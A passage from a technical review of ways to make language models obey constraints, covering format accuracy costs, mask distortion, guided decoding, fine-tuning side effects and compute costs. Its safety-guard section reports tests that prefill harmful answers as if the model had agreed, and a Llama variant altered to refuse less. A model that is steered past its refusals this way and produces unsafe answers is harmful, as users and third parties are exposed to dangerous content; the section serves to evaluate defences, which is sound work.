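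In a second set of tests, Meta-Ctrl raised the share of tasks that Llama 3 8B completed in the VirtualHome simulator from 21.3% to 90.4%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a much stronger model working without these rules, completed 65.2%. In the BEHAVIOR simulator, o1-preview did better. With Meta-Ctrl, 89% of Llama's plans ran to completion, close to o1-preview's 91%, but Llama completed only 34% of the tasks, compared with 81% for o1-preview. With gpt-oss-20B as the base model, Meta-Ctrl raised the share of BEHAVIOR plans that ran to completion from 51% to 90%, but the share that completed the task stayed at 40%.

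## What else changes when a constraint is enforced?

A text can meet every constraint and still fail at its task, as with Meta-Ctrl's household plans. It can also become less accurate or less natural as compliance improves. Both the constraint itself and the method used to enforce it contribute to that loss.

### Unavoidable change and damage

Any method that always complies must diverge from the base model by at least −ln Z. The rest of its divergence is the distance between its output and the target distribution, which a better method could remove.

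Even a perfect method would produce some odd replies if a chat about films had to include "would" in reported speech, because the base model seldom uses it there. To measure the damage a method does, a researcher could compare its replies with unconstrained replies from the base model that happen to comply. Most studies instead compare constrained text with unconstrained text in general, so their figures combine the effect of the constraint itself with the damage done by the method.

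Format requirements are easier to interpret. An equation has the same solution in JSON as in prose, so asking for JSON shouldn't make the model more likely to get it wrong.

### The cost of asking for a format

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave mathematics, science and logic questions to six open-weight models. The models answered in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Lee and colleagues ran the format requests with and without a hard mask, which separates the effect of the prompt from that of the decoder.

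| Condition | Valid format (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5 |
| Format requested | 55.7 | 57.3 |
| Format requested and enforced by a mask | 92.2 | 55.7 |

Accuracy fell by 4.2 points when the prompt requested a format, and by another 1.6 when a mask enforced it. Changes in answer length may explain the loss. Most formatted answers were shorter than their free-text counterparts, and where the length changed most in either direction, over 40% of previously correct answers became wrong. Broken formatting doesn't explain the loss, because the scoring also looked for the answer in replies that failed to parse.

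When Qwen3 8B had to write in LaTeX, the quality of its writing also fell, from 51.5 to 37.8 out of 100 as rated by a language model. Removing the LaTeX commands before rating recovered only about a quarter of the loss, so the prose itself had become worse.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, performed no worse on average when the prompt only requested a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok improved on the logic puzzles, apparently because the template made them work through the clues more systematically.

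*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict this result for Haiku. A prompt requiring JSON cut Haiku's accuracy by 36 points on 100 hard competition problems. Fan also tested a "detailed prose" prompt, which asked for the same steps as the JSON prompt but allowed ordinary text.

| Model | Free reasoning (%) | Detailed prose (%) | JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
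| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The longer instructions account for 8 points of Haiku's loss and the JSON for the other 28. However, much of that loss arose because the token limit cut off Haiku's answers. Fan's JSON template had fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Lee and colleagues used simpler templates, which probably explains why the same model did well in their test.

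The token limit can't explain GPT-4o mini's result, because the model still lost 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens and none of its answers were cut off. On easy school problems, no model lost a significant amount. Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning when a model is near the limit of its ability. That fits GPT-4o mini, but Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate without JSON, so accuracy alone doesn't predict which model will lose points.

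The evidence for the strongest models is thin. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 harder competition problems, a difference of seven problems.

A format's syntax seems to matter less than how much room it leaves for the model to write out its reasoning. In one run, GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the hard problems in free text and 51% in its provider's JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields. When Fan forced it to answer through a function call, a structured request to another program, it wrote only the call's arguments, with no reasoning, and solved 10%.

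Letting the model reason first recovers most of the lost accuracy. Haiku's accuracy was 89.0% without JSON, 54.3% when it solved each problem and wrote JSON at the same time, and 82.0% when it solved the problem in ordinary text and then converted its solution to JSON. Lee and colleagues had their models answer freely in one request and reformat the answer in a second. This significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. Switching on the models' built-in reasoning helped in 43 but hurt in 11.

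Some constraints on form improve accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) examines problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and attributes this to the larger models' wordiness, which gives them more chances to go wrong. Those models got 66.5% of the problems right when prompted for a brief answer and 61.7% when told not to reason at all, so a short explanation helped them more than none.

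### Constraints that do not fit the request

A model can also give a worse answer by following an instruction that doesn't suit the request. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked two models for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Researchers in these fields publish much of their best-known work at conferences, so asking for journal articles ruled out many obvious answers. Students searched Google Scholar for every article the models listed and helped rate its authenticity from 0 for an invented article to 2 for a real one with accurate details.

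| Model | Reasoning | Broke the journal rule (%) | Authenticity (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 74.8 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 13.2 | 1.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal | 66.0 | 1.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | High | 26.0 | 1.37 |

Without reasoning, the models mostly listed real conference papers, which broke the rule. With reasoning, they complied far more often, but 11% to 13% of their records named a false publication for a real paper, such as a journal for a conference paper. Another 11% to 12% described papers that don't exist. A false journal reference is harder to spot than a conference paper because it looks correct until somebody checks it.

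Reasoning did some good as well as harm. With it, GPT-5.2 broke the rule 62 percentage points less often, and altered and invented papers together made up at most 25% of its records. Most of the violations it avoided must therefore have been replaced by something else, presumably real journal articles.

The prompt also required ten records with every field filled in and forbade any explanation, so a model that could not recall ten suitable articles had no permitted way to indicate this. A developer can reduce the risk of fabricated records by allowing an empty field or a shorter list.

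### How a hard mask changes the meaning

A mask can reverse the meaning of an answer. Suppose a model gives its opinion of a film in two words, and the mask bans the word "bad". Without the mask, the first word is "Not" 60% of the time and "Very" 40%. After "Not", the model writes "bad" 90% of the time and "good" 10%. After "Very", it writes "good" 90% of the time and "bad" 10%.

| Reply | Base model | Hard mask | Target |
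|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Very good | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Not good | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Very bad | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The base model's replies are favourable to the film 90% of the time. The mask allows either first word, because each can still lead to "good", so the probability of "Not" stays at 0.6. At the second word, the mask removes "bad" and gives all the probability to "good", so 60% of the masked replies are unfavourable. Under the target distribution, "Not" would be much less likely as the first word, because it seldom leads to a permitted reply.

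Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, express this distortion as a sum over the generation steps. At each step, the mask divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by a, the total probability that the base model gives them. This adds ln(1/a) to the divergence from the base model. In the film example, a is 1 at the first step. At the second, it is 0.1 after "Not" and 0.9 after "Very". The mask therefore multiplies the probability of "Not good" by 10 and that of "Very good" by only 1.11, whereas the target multiplies both by 2.38.

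The masked replies diverge from the base model's by 1.42 nats on average. The base model complies 42% of the time, so making every reply comply requires a divergence of at least 0.87 nats (−ln 0.42). Masking adds the other 0.55 nats, which the constraint doesn't require.

The distortion grows when one opening permits many endings and another permits few. *The Parser Already Knows* gives an example with five random binary digits, where a text that begins with 0 must contain only zeros. Masking produces 00000 half the time, although its probability should be 1/17.

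Reddy and colleagues show a similar failure in an ordinary task. They asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and used a mask to make it reply with a JSON object containing only the answer. It gave 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. When the model first wrote a draft in free text and then produced the JSON with the draft in its context, it gave 14. The draft also made the JSON symbols more probable, so the mask had less to change.

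Across six models and four sets of problems, drafting first raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%. That gain combines the effect of reducing the mask's distortion with the benefit of letting the model work through the problem in a draft. Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same with and without the mask, so the 1.6 points they attribute to it are a better estimate of its distortion under typical format constraints.

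However, an average can hide severe failures. When Lee and colleagues used a mask to make GPT-5.4 nano answer mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points. It wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. On an XML prompt, its predecessor, GPT-5 nano, scored 86.7%, while the newer model scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON.

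Several methods correct the distorted probabilities while keeping the mask's guarantee. Dang and colleagues first strengthen this guarantee with a mask that removes any token after which the text could no longer finish within its token limit. This mask prevents unclosed brackets but still distorts the probabilities, so they also weight the permitted tokens with a hidden Markov model, much as Ctrl-G does.

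*The Parser Already Knows* proposes a smaller correction, called SHIM. It learns from labelled prefixes, as FUDGE does, but needs only 1,000 texts from the base model. SHIM uses the candidate token and the position in the grammar, which the masking program already tracks, instead of reading the whole prefix. On average, its divergence from the target was between a fifth and a quarter of the mask's. An earlier method, ASAp, learns the correction by sampling repeatedly, but it can take thousands of samples to start converging, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025).

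Masks improve accuracy when the format is part of the task. A program can't run a malformed function call, even if its content is sensible. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) enforced the format of such calls in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Its accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% with random sampling.

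### Forced phrases and repetition

Guided decoding with a future discriminator leaves most alternatives available, but strong guidance can still push a reply off topic. Glandorf and colleagues give an example from a conversation about Winston Churchill's Nobel Prize and the opening lines of novels. The last speaker mentioned that literature was once an Olympic event. The reply must use "would" for an imagined situation and invert the subject and verb after "not only".

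GPT-3.5, given only the prompt, wrote a joke about winning a gold medal for reading. The reply stayed on the subject but used only the first construction. The guided Llama's reply began "Not only wasn't I surprised that Winston Churchill won the Nobel Prize" and added that it would have expected something more serious than a children's book. This reply did not address the Olympics, and it mixed up Churchill's work with a children's book from earlier in the chat. The hybrid's reply began "Not only were women not allowed to participate", a topic that neither speaker had raised.

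Some of this awkwardness comes from the constraint itself, because "not only" doesn't fit naturally anywhere in the conversation. The strength of the guidance also matters. In the tuning experiment, quality fell steadily as the discriminators' weight increased.

Fluency doesn't always decline steadily as control gets stronger. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, describe "attribute collapse", in which fluency drops rapidly once the control strength passes a critical value and the text becomes unusable. A developer therefore can't safely predict fluency at strong settings from results at mild ones.

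Whether guidance causes repetition depends on whether the score keeps rewarding something already in the text. A decoder that adds a fixed bonus to topic words applies it again each time a word recurs, while the grammar formula stops rewarding a construction once it is present.

### A safety guard and ordinary requests

A classifier that reads unfinished text can also interrupt the model instead of reweighting every token. *SAFENUDGE* (Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich, 2025) uses one to detect answers that are becoming unsafe. If the estimated risk passes a threshold, the system inserts a hidden sentence into the model's context, stating that the answer was about to become unsafe and should be safe instead. The model then continues, usually with related but harmless text.

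They tested SafeNudge on Llama 3.1 8B with 260 harmful requests, starting each answer as though the model had already agreed to help. They also gave the model 260 ordinary tasks from IFEval to measure how much SafeNudge reduced its performance. One version of SafeNudge used a small classifier that uses Llama's internal activations, and another used WildGuard, a separate language model trained to recognise unsafe text. They evaluated the results with WildGuard and a similar model, Llama Guard.

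| Method | Unsafe, by WildGuard (%) | Unsafe, by Llama Guard (%) | IFEval (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 78.8 | 55.4 | 60.8 | 5.4 |
| FUDGE-style decoding | 71.5 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 20.2 |
| SafeNudge, small classifier | 45.0 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 6.6 |
| SafeNudge, WildGuard | 41.5 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 6.1 |
| Model reviews its finished answer | 21.5 | 13.1 | 48.5 | 17.2 |

SafeNudge roughly halved the share of unsafe answers, whether WildGuard or Llama Guard judged them, and hardly affected fluency. Of its two versions, WildGuard rated the one that used WildGuard slightly safer, while Llama Guard rated the one that used the small classifier safer, so the difference between them may only reflect the choice of judge.

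Enforcing the constraint lowered scores on ordinary instructions by 5.0 to 5.8 percentage points, or 13 to 15 of the 260 tasks. False alarms probably caused the drop, because a warning inserted into a harmless answer can divert it from what the user asked for. The small classifier might raise more false alarms on other kinds of ordinary requests, because its harmless training examples included answers to other IFEval tasks.

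Having the model review its finished answer and replace it with a refusal made it much safer but lowered its IFEval score by 12 points. A developer can also adjust SafeNudge's threshold. Lowering it catches more unsafe answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

The FUDGE-style decoder reduced unsafe answers by only 7 to 10 points and nearly quadrupled perplexity. Fonseca and colleagues wrote this version themselves and changed the original method, so the result is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned FUDGE would do.

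### What else fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which prompting and guided decoding do not, so it can also change how the model handles requests unrelated to the constraint. The model can lose skills that the training examples never use, because losing them doesn't increase the training loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The clearest side effect in the grammar study was that the fine-tuned Llama copied the style of the people in its training dialogues. In the conversation about Churchill, it replied "I did not. I wonder if that's why I'm not a writer," as if it were a person talking about their career. Its replies improved in the study's second task, which used a different prompt, so a developer who tests a fine-tuned model with only one kind of prompt could miss a change that appears with another.

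Training can also affect a model's answers to requests that contain no special constraint. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded Tülu only for passing programmed checks, its answers to ordinary requests got worse.

The SafeNudge experiments show that a model's safety behaviour can change with little effect on its instruction-following score. Fonseca and colleagues also tested an "uncensored" variant of the same Llama model, which other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. WildGuard classified 98.5% of its answers to the harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 78.8% for the original. Yet it scored 60.0% on IFEval, almost the same as the original's 60.8%. Its developers weakened its safety on purpose, so this isn't evidence that training on grammar or word counts would do so by accident. But a good score for following instructions can't rule out such a change, so a developer has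 to test refusals separately.

The altered model was also harder to steer. SafeNudge reduced its rate of unsafe answers only from 98.5% to 93.5%. The inserted sentence works by prompting the model to continue safely, and this model was much less likely to do so.

### Undoing a constraint

A developer can remove an instruction from the next request without changing the model. In an ongoing conversation, though, the earlier replies stay in the context, so a chatbot that has given ten five-word answers may keep answering that briefly. Starting a new conversation removes that influence.

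Guided decoding is just as easy to switch off, and its strength can vary between requests. A tutoring service could use the "would" discriminator for one learner and none for another, with the same model serving both.

Changed weights affect every request the model handles. After full fine-tuning, the developer needs a saved copy of the original to undo the change reliably, because training on the old kind of text won't restore every weight to its previous value. LoRA avoids this problem if the developer keeps the correction separate from the original weights. Glandorf and colleagues trained such a correction, with 67 million weights. A server could apply it only to language learners' requests. Detaching it removes both the copied style and the grammar training. The developer can't remove only one, because the same matrices hold both.

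## What does each method cost to build and run?

Fine-tuning Llama, the largest computing job in the 2025 grammar study, took about 48 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour on one graphics processor). Training the grammar detectors took about one GPU hour, and calls to commercial models cost about $75. But the researchers expected people's time to be the main obstacle to a larger system. They estimated that detectors for all 1,222 skills in the English Grammar Profile would require more than 1,200 hours of annotators' work.

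### Labels and training

Guided decoding and fine-tuning both need labelled sentences. The same sentences train the discriminators for guided decoding and the detectors that select the fine-tuning examples, so a developer who drops one method still has to pay for the labels.

We can roughly compare the costs in dollars by assuming that labelling costs $12 an hour and a GPU hour costs $3. The labelling rate is what McCurdy and colleagues paid online raters for yes-or-no judgements about grammar. We also assume that each cost grows in proportion to the number of skills.

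| Cost | 29 skills, as in the study | All 1,222 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | $340 | $14,400 |
| Training detectors | $3 | $130 |
| Fine-tuning | $144 | $6,100 |

Labelling costs more than twice as much as fine-tuning and over a hundred times as much as training the detectors. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because trained linguists charge more than $12 an hour. Training the discriminators adds a small cost, although they train on many prefixes of each sentence.

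Spending more may not solve the whole problem either. The researchers reached sufficient precision for at least half, but not all, of the skills in their three grammar categories, and had particular difficulty at C2, the highest level.

Labels are cheap when a program can produce them. For their couplet task, Yang and Klein used rules to label the metre, rhyme and sentence endings of 10 million ordinary texts generated by GPT-2, which took computing time but no human annotators. Taggers and existing classifiers produced InstructCTG's millions of instructions in the same way.

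Every method, including prompting, also needs a judge to measure whether it works. A language model can now do much of this without labelled training data. McCurdy and colleagues checked GPT-5-nano's judgments against those of 11 people, who needed 10 to 15 minutes each. At $12 an hour, their time comes to $22 to $33 in total. The check covered only 99 texts, so a developer with hundreds of constraints would need a larger one.

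### Programs in place of labels

GPT-5.4 wrote usable checking programs for nearly all the grammar skills without any labelled examples. A much cheaper model did nearly as well at most levels. McCurdy and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write a set of programs, and used each set to steer Llama 3.1 8B with 16 parallel candidates. These are the resulting satisfaction rates at four levels:

| Level | Programs by GPT-4o mini (%) | Programs by GPT-5.4 (%) |
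|---|---|---|
| A1 | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| B2 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| C1 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| C2 | 65.9 | 74.6 |

A teacher can read such a program and correct it, which is hardly possible with a trained classifier. But the programs call a parser, and parsers usually learn from hand-labelled sentences, so this approach still depends on other people's labelling. McCurdy and colleagues point out that parsers of this quality and catalogues like the English Grammar Profile exist mainly for English. For many other languages, a developer would have to build them first.

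Writing rules also requires knowledge of the subject. Yidou-Weng and colleagues needed to know which household objects open, switch on or hold water before Meta-Ctrl could enforce a robot's plan. In VirtualHome, the task descriptions supplied 82% of the conditions that actions had to meet. In BEHAVIOR, they supplied only 24%, and the rest came from a public catalogue of objects and five rules that the researchers added. The resulting rules were too strict and rejected 17% of the benchmark's reference plans.

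Meta-Ctrl's other preparation, training hidden Markov models to forecast whether a plan will comply, proved largely unnecessary. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained these models on up to a million texts sampled from the base model for each type of task. When they replaced the action-level model with an untrained one that treats all actions as equally likely, Llama 3 8B completed 90.7% of one set of VirtualHome tasks, compared with 90.4% with the trained model.

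A strong language model can label text for tone or humour, since a short program can't. Ashok and Póczos used GPT-3.5 for this.

### An estimate of the extra arithmetic

Prompting and fine-tuning add almost no computation during generation, while guided decoding adds some at every token. The following estimate of that added computation assumes a base model with 8 billion weights and a classifier with 110 million, the size of the standard BERT model.

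A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per weight for each token it processes. The base model therefore performs about 16 billion operations to generate one token, if it caches its intermediate results for the earlier tokens. The classifier performs 0.22 billion operations per token, so scoring one candidate takes 6.6 billion if it reprocesses a 30-token prefix.

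| Candidates scored per step | Classifier's operations | Relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 billion | 4 times |
| 200 | 1,320 billion | about 80 times |

Adding more constraints takes almost no extra computation if they share the classifier's encoder, the large part that turns a text into a list of numbers. BERT's list has 768 numbers, so an output layer for one more constraint takes about 1,500 operations per candidate. With a separate classifier for each constraint, six constraints would take six times as much classifier computation as one.

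Most of the computation comes from reprocessing the prefix for each candidate word. BERT processes text in both directions, so a new word at the end changes its representation of every earlier word. A left-to-right classifier can store its results for the prefix and process only the candidate. For a classifier of the same size, that would cut the extra arithmetic to 0.14 times the base model's with 10 candidates and to 2.75 times with 200.

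For properties such as metre, Yang and Klein used small left-to-right networks with 300 units per layer. Their decoder scored 200 candidates at each step, but no test set took more than 15 minutes on a single GPU.

### Measured speeds

The slowdown in the grammar study was much smaller than the estimate might suggest.

| Version | Words per minute | Time per word, relative to prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
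| GPT-3.5, prompted | 1,650 | – |
| Llama 3, prompted | 695 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 634 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3, guided | 524 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3, hybrid | 344 | 2.02 |

GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's computers, so its speed can't be compared with theirs. Even the hybrid generated text almost four times as fast as a learner reads.

Guided decoding increased the time per word by a third, far less than the 400% or more that the arithmetic alone would imply. One likely reason is that the decoder ignored tokens with a probability below 0.001, which often leaves far fewer than 200 candidates. A more general reason is that arithmetic seldom limits the speed of a model generating a single text. Most of the time goes to fetching weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, the base model's weights take up 16 gigabytes and the classifier's take up 0.22.

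Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, measured this effect on a laptop, where a 2-billion-weight model took only 1.6 times as long to process eight tokens in one run as to process one. Data-centre chips have even more spare computing capacity. An Nvidia A100 takes about 10 milliseconds to read 16 gigabytes of weights, and at its peak speed it could do all the classifier's work for 200 candidates in about 4 milliseconds.

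This spare capacity disappears on a busy server. When the server generates replies for many users together, it reads the weights once for all of them, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the overhead of guidance moves closer to the estimate.

The hybrid was slower than expected from the speed of each part alone. The discriminators added 28 milliseconds per word to the original Llama but 80 to the fine-tuned one. Perhaps the fine-tuned model spread its probability over more tokens, so the discriminators had more candidates to score.

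The fine-tuned model probably lost 10% of its speed because the server kept the LoRA correction separate from the original weights, which adds work that merging them would remove. Even unmerged, it took 20 milliseconds less per word than the guided model. At that rate, fine-tuning makes up for its 47 additional GPU hours after about 8.5 million words, or 280,000 replies of 30 words. This estimate counts only computing time and assumes similar processors. However, the guided model met more of the constraints.

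### The cost of several candidates

Running more candidates in parallel slows sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). In the tutoring experiment of McCurdy and colleagues, models with up to 1.5 billion weights still produced more than 100 words a minute with 32 candidates. With the same number of candidates, Llama 3.1 8B slowed to 60 words a minute, which is slower than a learner reads.

Words per minute understate the delay, because the learner can't start reading until the system has completed all the candidates and chosen the best one. At 60 words a minute, a learner would wait half a minute for a 30-word reply. With guided decoding along a single path, each word is final once chosen, so the learner can start reading at once.

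More candidates also take more memory. McCurdy and colleagues recorded the peak use, in gibibytes, over three of the dialogue tasks:

| Model and hardware | 1 candidate | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPU | 16.6 | 24.2 | 38.9 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2 0.5B, GPU | 1.7 | 5.2 | 15.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 2 0.5B, ordinary processor | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 7.5 |

Llama's figures level off because the GPU's 40 gibibytes of memory were nearly full. Qwen used less memory with 16 candidates than with eight, which suggests that much of the memory use depends on how the software reserves and releases memory. In support of this, a compressed Llama running without steering on an ordinary processor used 9.0 gibibytes to generate 32 texts in parallel, only slightly more than the 7.9 it used for one. Better software could therefore greatly reduce the memory SMC needs on a GPU.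 The 0.5-billion-weight model already fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop.

### Rules that cost little or save time

Some guarantees add no measurable time per token. Meta-Ctrl took a median of 20.6 milliseconds per token, compared with 20.9 for the same model without constraints. It does most of its calculations before generation starts. Building the automata took about 3 seconds per task, more than three times the 0.9 seconds needed to generate a typical VirtualHome plan of about 43 tokens. A chatbot that applies the same rules to every reply could build its automata once and reuse them. Meta-Ctrl also used up to 32 gibibytes of memory, about half of it for the model itself.

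A strict format can even make generation faster. Suppose a JSON record must contain a name and then an age. Once the model has finished the name, the punctuation and the word "age" that follow are fixed. A decoder can insert this text itself and have the model process it together with the last chosen token in a single forward pass.

Asadulaev tested a decoder that skips generating text the format dictates, using six tasks that involved extracting facts into JSON. It needed 226 runs of the model and 1.89 seconds, compared with 343 runs and 3.34 seconds for an ordinary mask, and still got all 45 checked facts right. Part of the gain came from computing the mask on the GPU, which took at most 18 microseconds per step. A widely used decoder that also skips dictated text took 2.41 seconds. These savings depend on the format dictating much of the output, so banning one word or requiring a certain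 tone would save nothing.

### Long prompts

Prompting needs no training, but the model has to process the instructions. Suppose an AI tutor's standing instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and the tutor writes ten replies of 40 tokens each. If the server reprocesses the instructions for every reply, it handles 10,000 instruction tokens to produce 400 tokens of replies.

Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated processing of instructions. The server stores the model's intermediate results for the start of the prompt and reuses them as long as that part doesn't change. The server then processes 1,000 tokens of instructions instead of 10,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, the stored results take up about 125 mebibytes, and one copy can serve every user with the same instructions.

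The learner would notice the difference less than the operator would, because a model handles prompt tokens in parallel. An A100 at peak speed could process the 1,000 tokens in about a twentieth of a second. The longer context adds only about 3% to the arithmetic for each new token.

The order of the prompt determines how much computation a cache can save. In the grammar experiments, the list of constructions came before the dialogue. If a tutor changed the target constructions at every turn, the server would have to process the whole dialogue again each time. Putting the list last would let the server reuse its work on the rest of the prompt.

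The grammar study suggests that a prompt covering all 86 categories of the English Grammar Profile might exceed the model's context window, the longest text it can take in, and that guided decoding could then be the only suitable method. Current leading models accept far longer prompts, so the limit now is more likely to be how many instructions a model can follow at once.

### Access to the model

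The cheapest method on paper may be unavailable if the model runs on somebody else's computers.

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Finished text |
| Hard mask | A format option from the provider, or control of decoding |
| Guided decoding | Probabilities for each next token, and control over which one the model continues from |
| SMC with checking programs | Samples that continue from any given prefix |
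| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, or a service that trains them |

Yang and Klein emphasise that FUDGE needs a model's logits but not its weights. A commercial service that returns some token probabilities can therefore be enough, as it was for DExperts with GPT-3. But the discriminator has to act on each token before the model continues, so a 40-token reply takes 40 requests. With a 500-token prompt and no caching, the service would process more than 20,000 tokens to produce that reply. Guided decoding is much more practical on a model that the developer runs.

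SMC does not need logits if it draws every token from the base model, because the candidates' weights then depend only on the programs' scores. The service must still let the developer supply the start of a reply for the model to continue.

Commercial providers can enforce a format without giving out logits by applying the mask themselves, as OpenAI does in GPT-4o mini's JSON mode. This works only for formats the provider supports, so customers can't use it to apply their own discriminator. Similarly, a fine-tuning service may let customers use the trained model but not download its weights, so they can't add their own decoder. These options differ between models and change over time, so a developer should check the documentation for the exact model before paying for labels.

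### Changing the base model

Guided decoding usually also needs a discriminator that uses the same tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, as the language model. One tokeniser may treat "cycling" as a single token while another splits it into "cycl" and "ing", so a token that one model scores may not exist in the other's vocabulary. Yang and Klein note that a developer can freely switch to a larger model if it divides text in the same way.

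A classifier can use a different tokeniser from the language model if the decoder first turns each candidate prefix back into text. This adds work, and the classifier may misjudge a prefix that ends partway through a word.

Programs that read ordinary text don't have to be rewritten for each tokeniser. McCurdy and colleagues used the same hand-written checks with Llama and Qwen models, which have different tokenisers. Meta-Ctrl does use token rules, but it rebuilds them automatically for a new tokeniser. Yidou-Weng and colleagues adapted it to Qwen3-8B by changing about 40 lines of code and to Gemma-3-12B by changing about 35, without any training. The two models completed 90.7% and 89.4% of the VirtualHome tasks, respectively.

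A LoRA correction fits only the model it was trained on. Replacing the Llama model in the grammar study would mean repeating the 48 GPU hours of fine-tuning, although the labelled sentences and dialogue examples could be reused. A developer can use the same prompt with a new model without any training, but has to test its wording again.

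## Does combining the methods help?

The hybrid in the grammar study combined an instruction, fine-tuning and guided decoding. Its replies got the lowest quality ratings of the four Llama versions, and its lead over guided decoding alone disappeared when a second judge rescored the replies. Other combinations have done much better than either method alone.

### What a better model leaves to the decoder

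Guided decoding has to change the model's output distribution less if the model already tends to comply. In the "On Sundays I" example, the unguided model uses "enjoy" with an "-ing" verb 19.5% of the time. Making every reply comply means shifting the distribution by at least 1.63 nats (−ln 0.195). If an instruction or fine-tuning first raises the rate to 60%, the minimum shift left for guided decoding is 0.51 nats (−ln 0.60). Rejection sampling would then need 1.7 attempts per reply on average instead of 5.1.

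The improved model might look like this:

| Next token | Probability | True chance of complying | New probability, exact scores | New probability, old scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| enjoy | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| usually | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Combining the methods doesn't necessarily make the total change from the original model smaller. The instruction or the training has already changed the model's output, perhaps more than the constraint required, and guided decoding preserves any side effects of that change.

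### Why the gains may not add up

The last column of the table shows the result of keeping a discriminator trained on the original model's text. Its scores are still 0.05, 0.90 and 0.20, although the improved model completes "On Sundays I usually" correctly twice as often as the original. The decoder therefore uses "usually" too rarely, which only makes the output somewhat less varied. A score that is too high would reduce compliance. For example, if fine-tuning had taught the model to write "I enjoy jazz", 0.90 would be too high for "enjoy", and the decoder would favour an opening that often fails.

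Two methods may also fix the same cases. Suppose a model fails in 40% of cases and each method alone halves that rate. If the methods work independently, using both lowers the failure rate to 10%. If both fix the same easy half of the failures, the rate is 20% and the second method adds nothing.

Combining methods can add to the side effects without adding to the gains. For example, a model fine-tuned on terse examples may leave few natural places for a construction that guided decoding then forces in.

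### What went wrong with the hybrid

The rescored replies allow a rough test of whether the two methods' effects overlap. By GPT-5-nano's scoring, fine-tuning left 95% of the prompted model's failures and guided decoding left 67%. If the two effects were independent, multiplying these shares would predict the share of failures left by the hybrid. The table gives this prediction separately for each number of requested constructions.

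| Constructions requested | Guided decoding (%) | Predicted hybrid (%) | Actual hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 69.8 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 60.0 |
| 6 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 |
| Average | 69.1 | 70.6 | 68.5 |

Even if fine-tuning and guided decoding had fixed entirely different cases, the hybrid should have led guided decoding by only 1.5 points, about the size of the sampling error. It had no clear lead mainly because fine-tuning had so little to add. The averages can't show whether the two methods also fixed some of the same cases.

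Glandorf and colleagues found that constructions that were hard for one method were hard for the others too. This could be because the methods overlap in what they can do, but also because the conversations didn't suit those constructions. All the versions answered the same 1,322 test cases, so comparing their results case by case could settle the question.

The hybrid did fall well short of the prediction when the prompt requested six constructions. The shortfall was even larger, at 10 points, when measured with the study's own detectors. Short replies are one possible cause. Turns in the three dialogue collections used for fine-tuning average only 14 to 19 words, which leaves little room for six constructions. If the fine-tuned model copied that length along with the style, stronger guidance couldn't make up for it.

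A mismatch between the discriminators and the fine-tuned model is a less likely explanation. The discriminators were trained mostly on sentences from the same three collections. Fine-tuning should therefore have brought the model's output closer to their training data, so a mismatch should have hurt the original Llama more.

The loss of quality is harder to put down to chance. This table shows how far each version fell below the prompted Llama on GPT-4o's five-point scales:

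| Scale | Fine-tuning | Guided decoding | Sum of the two | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
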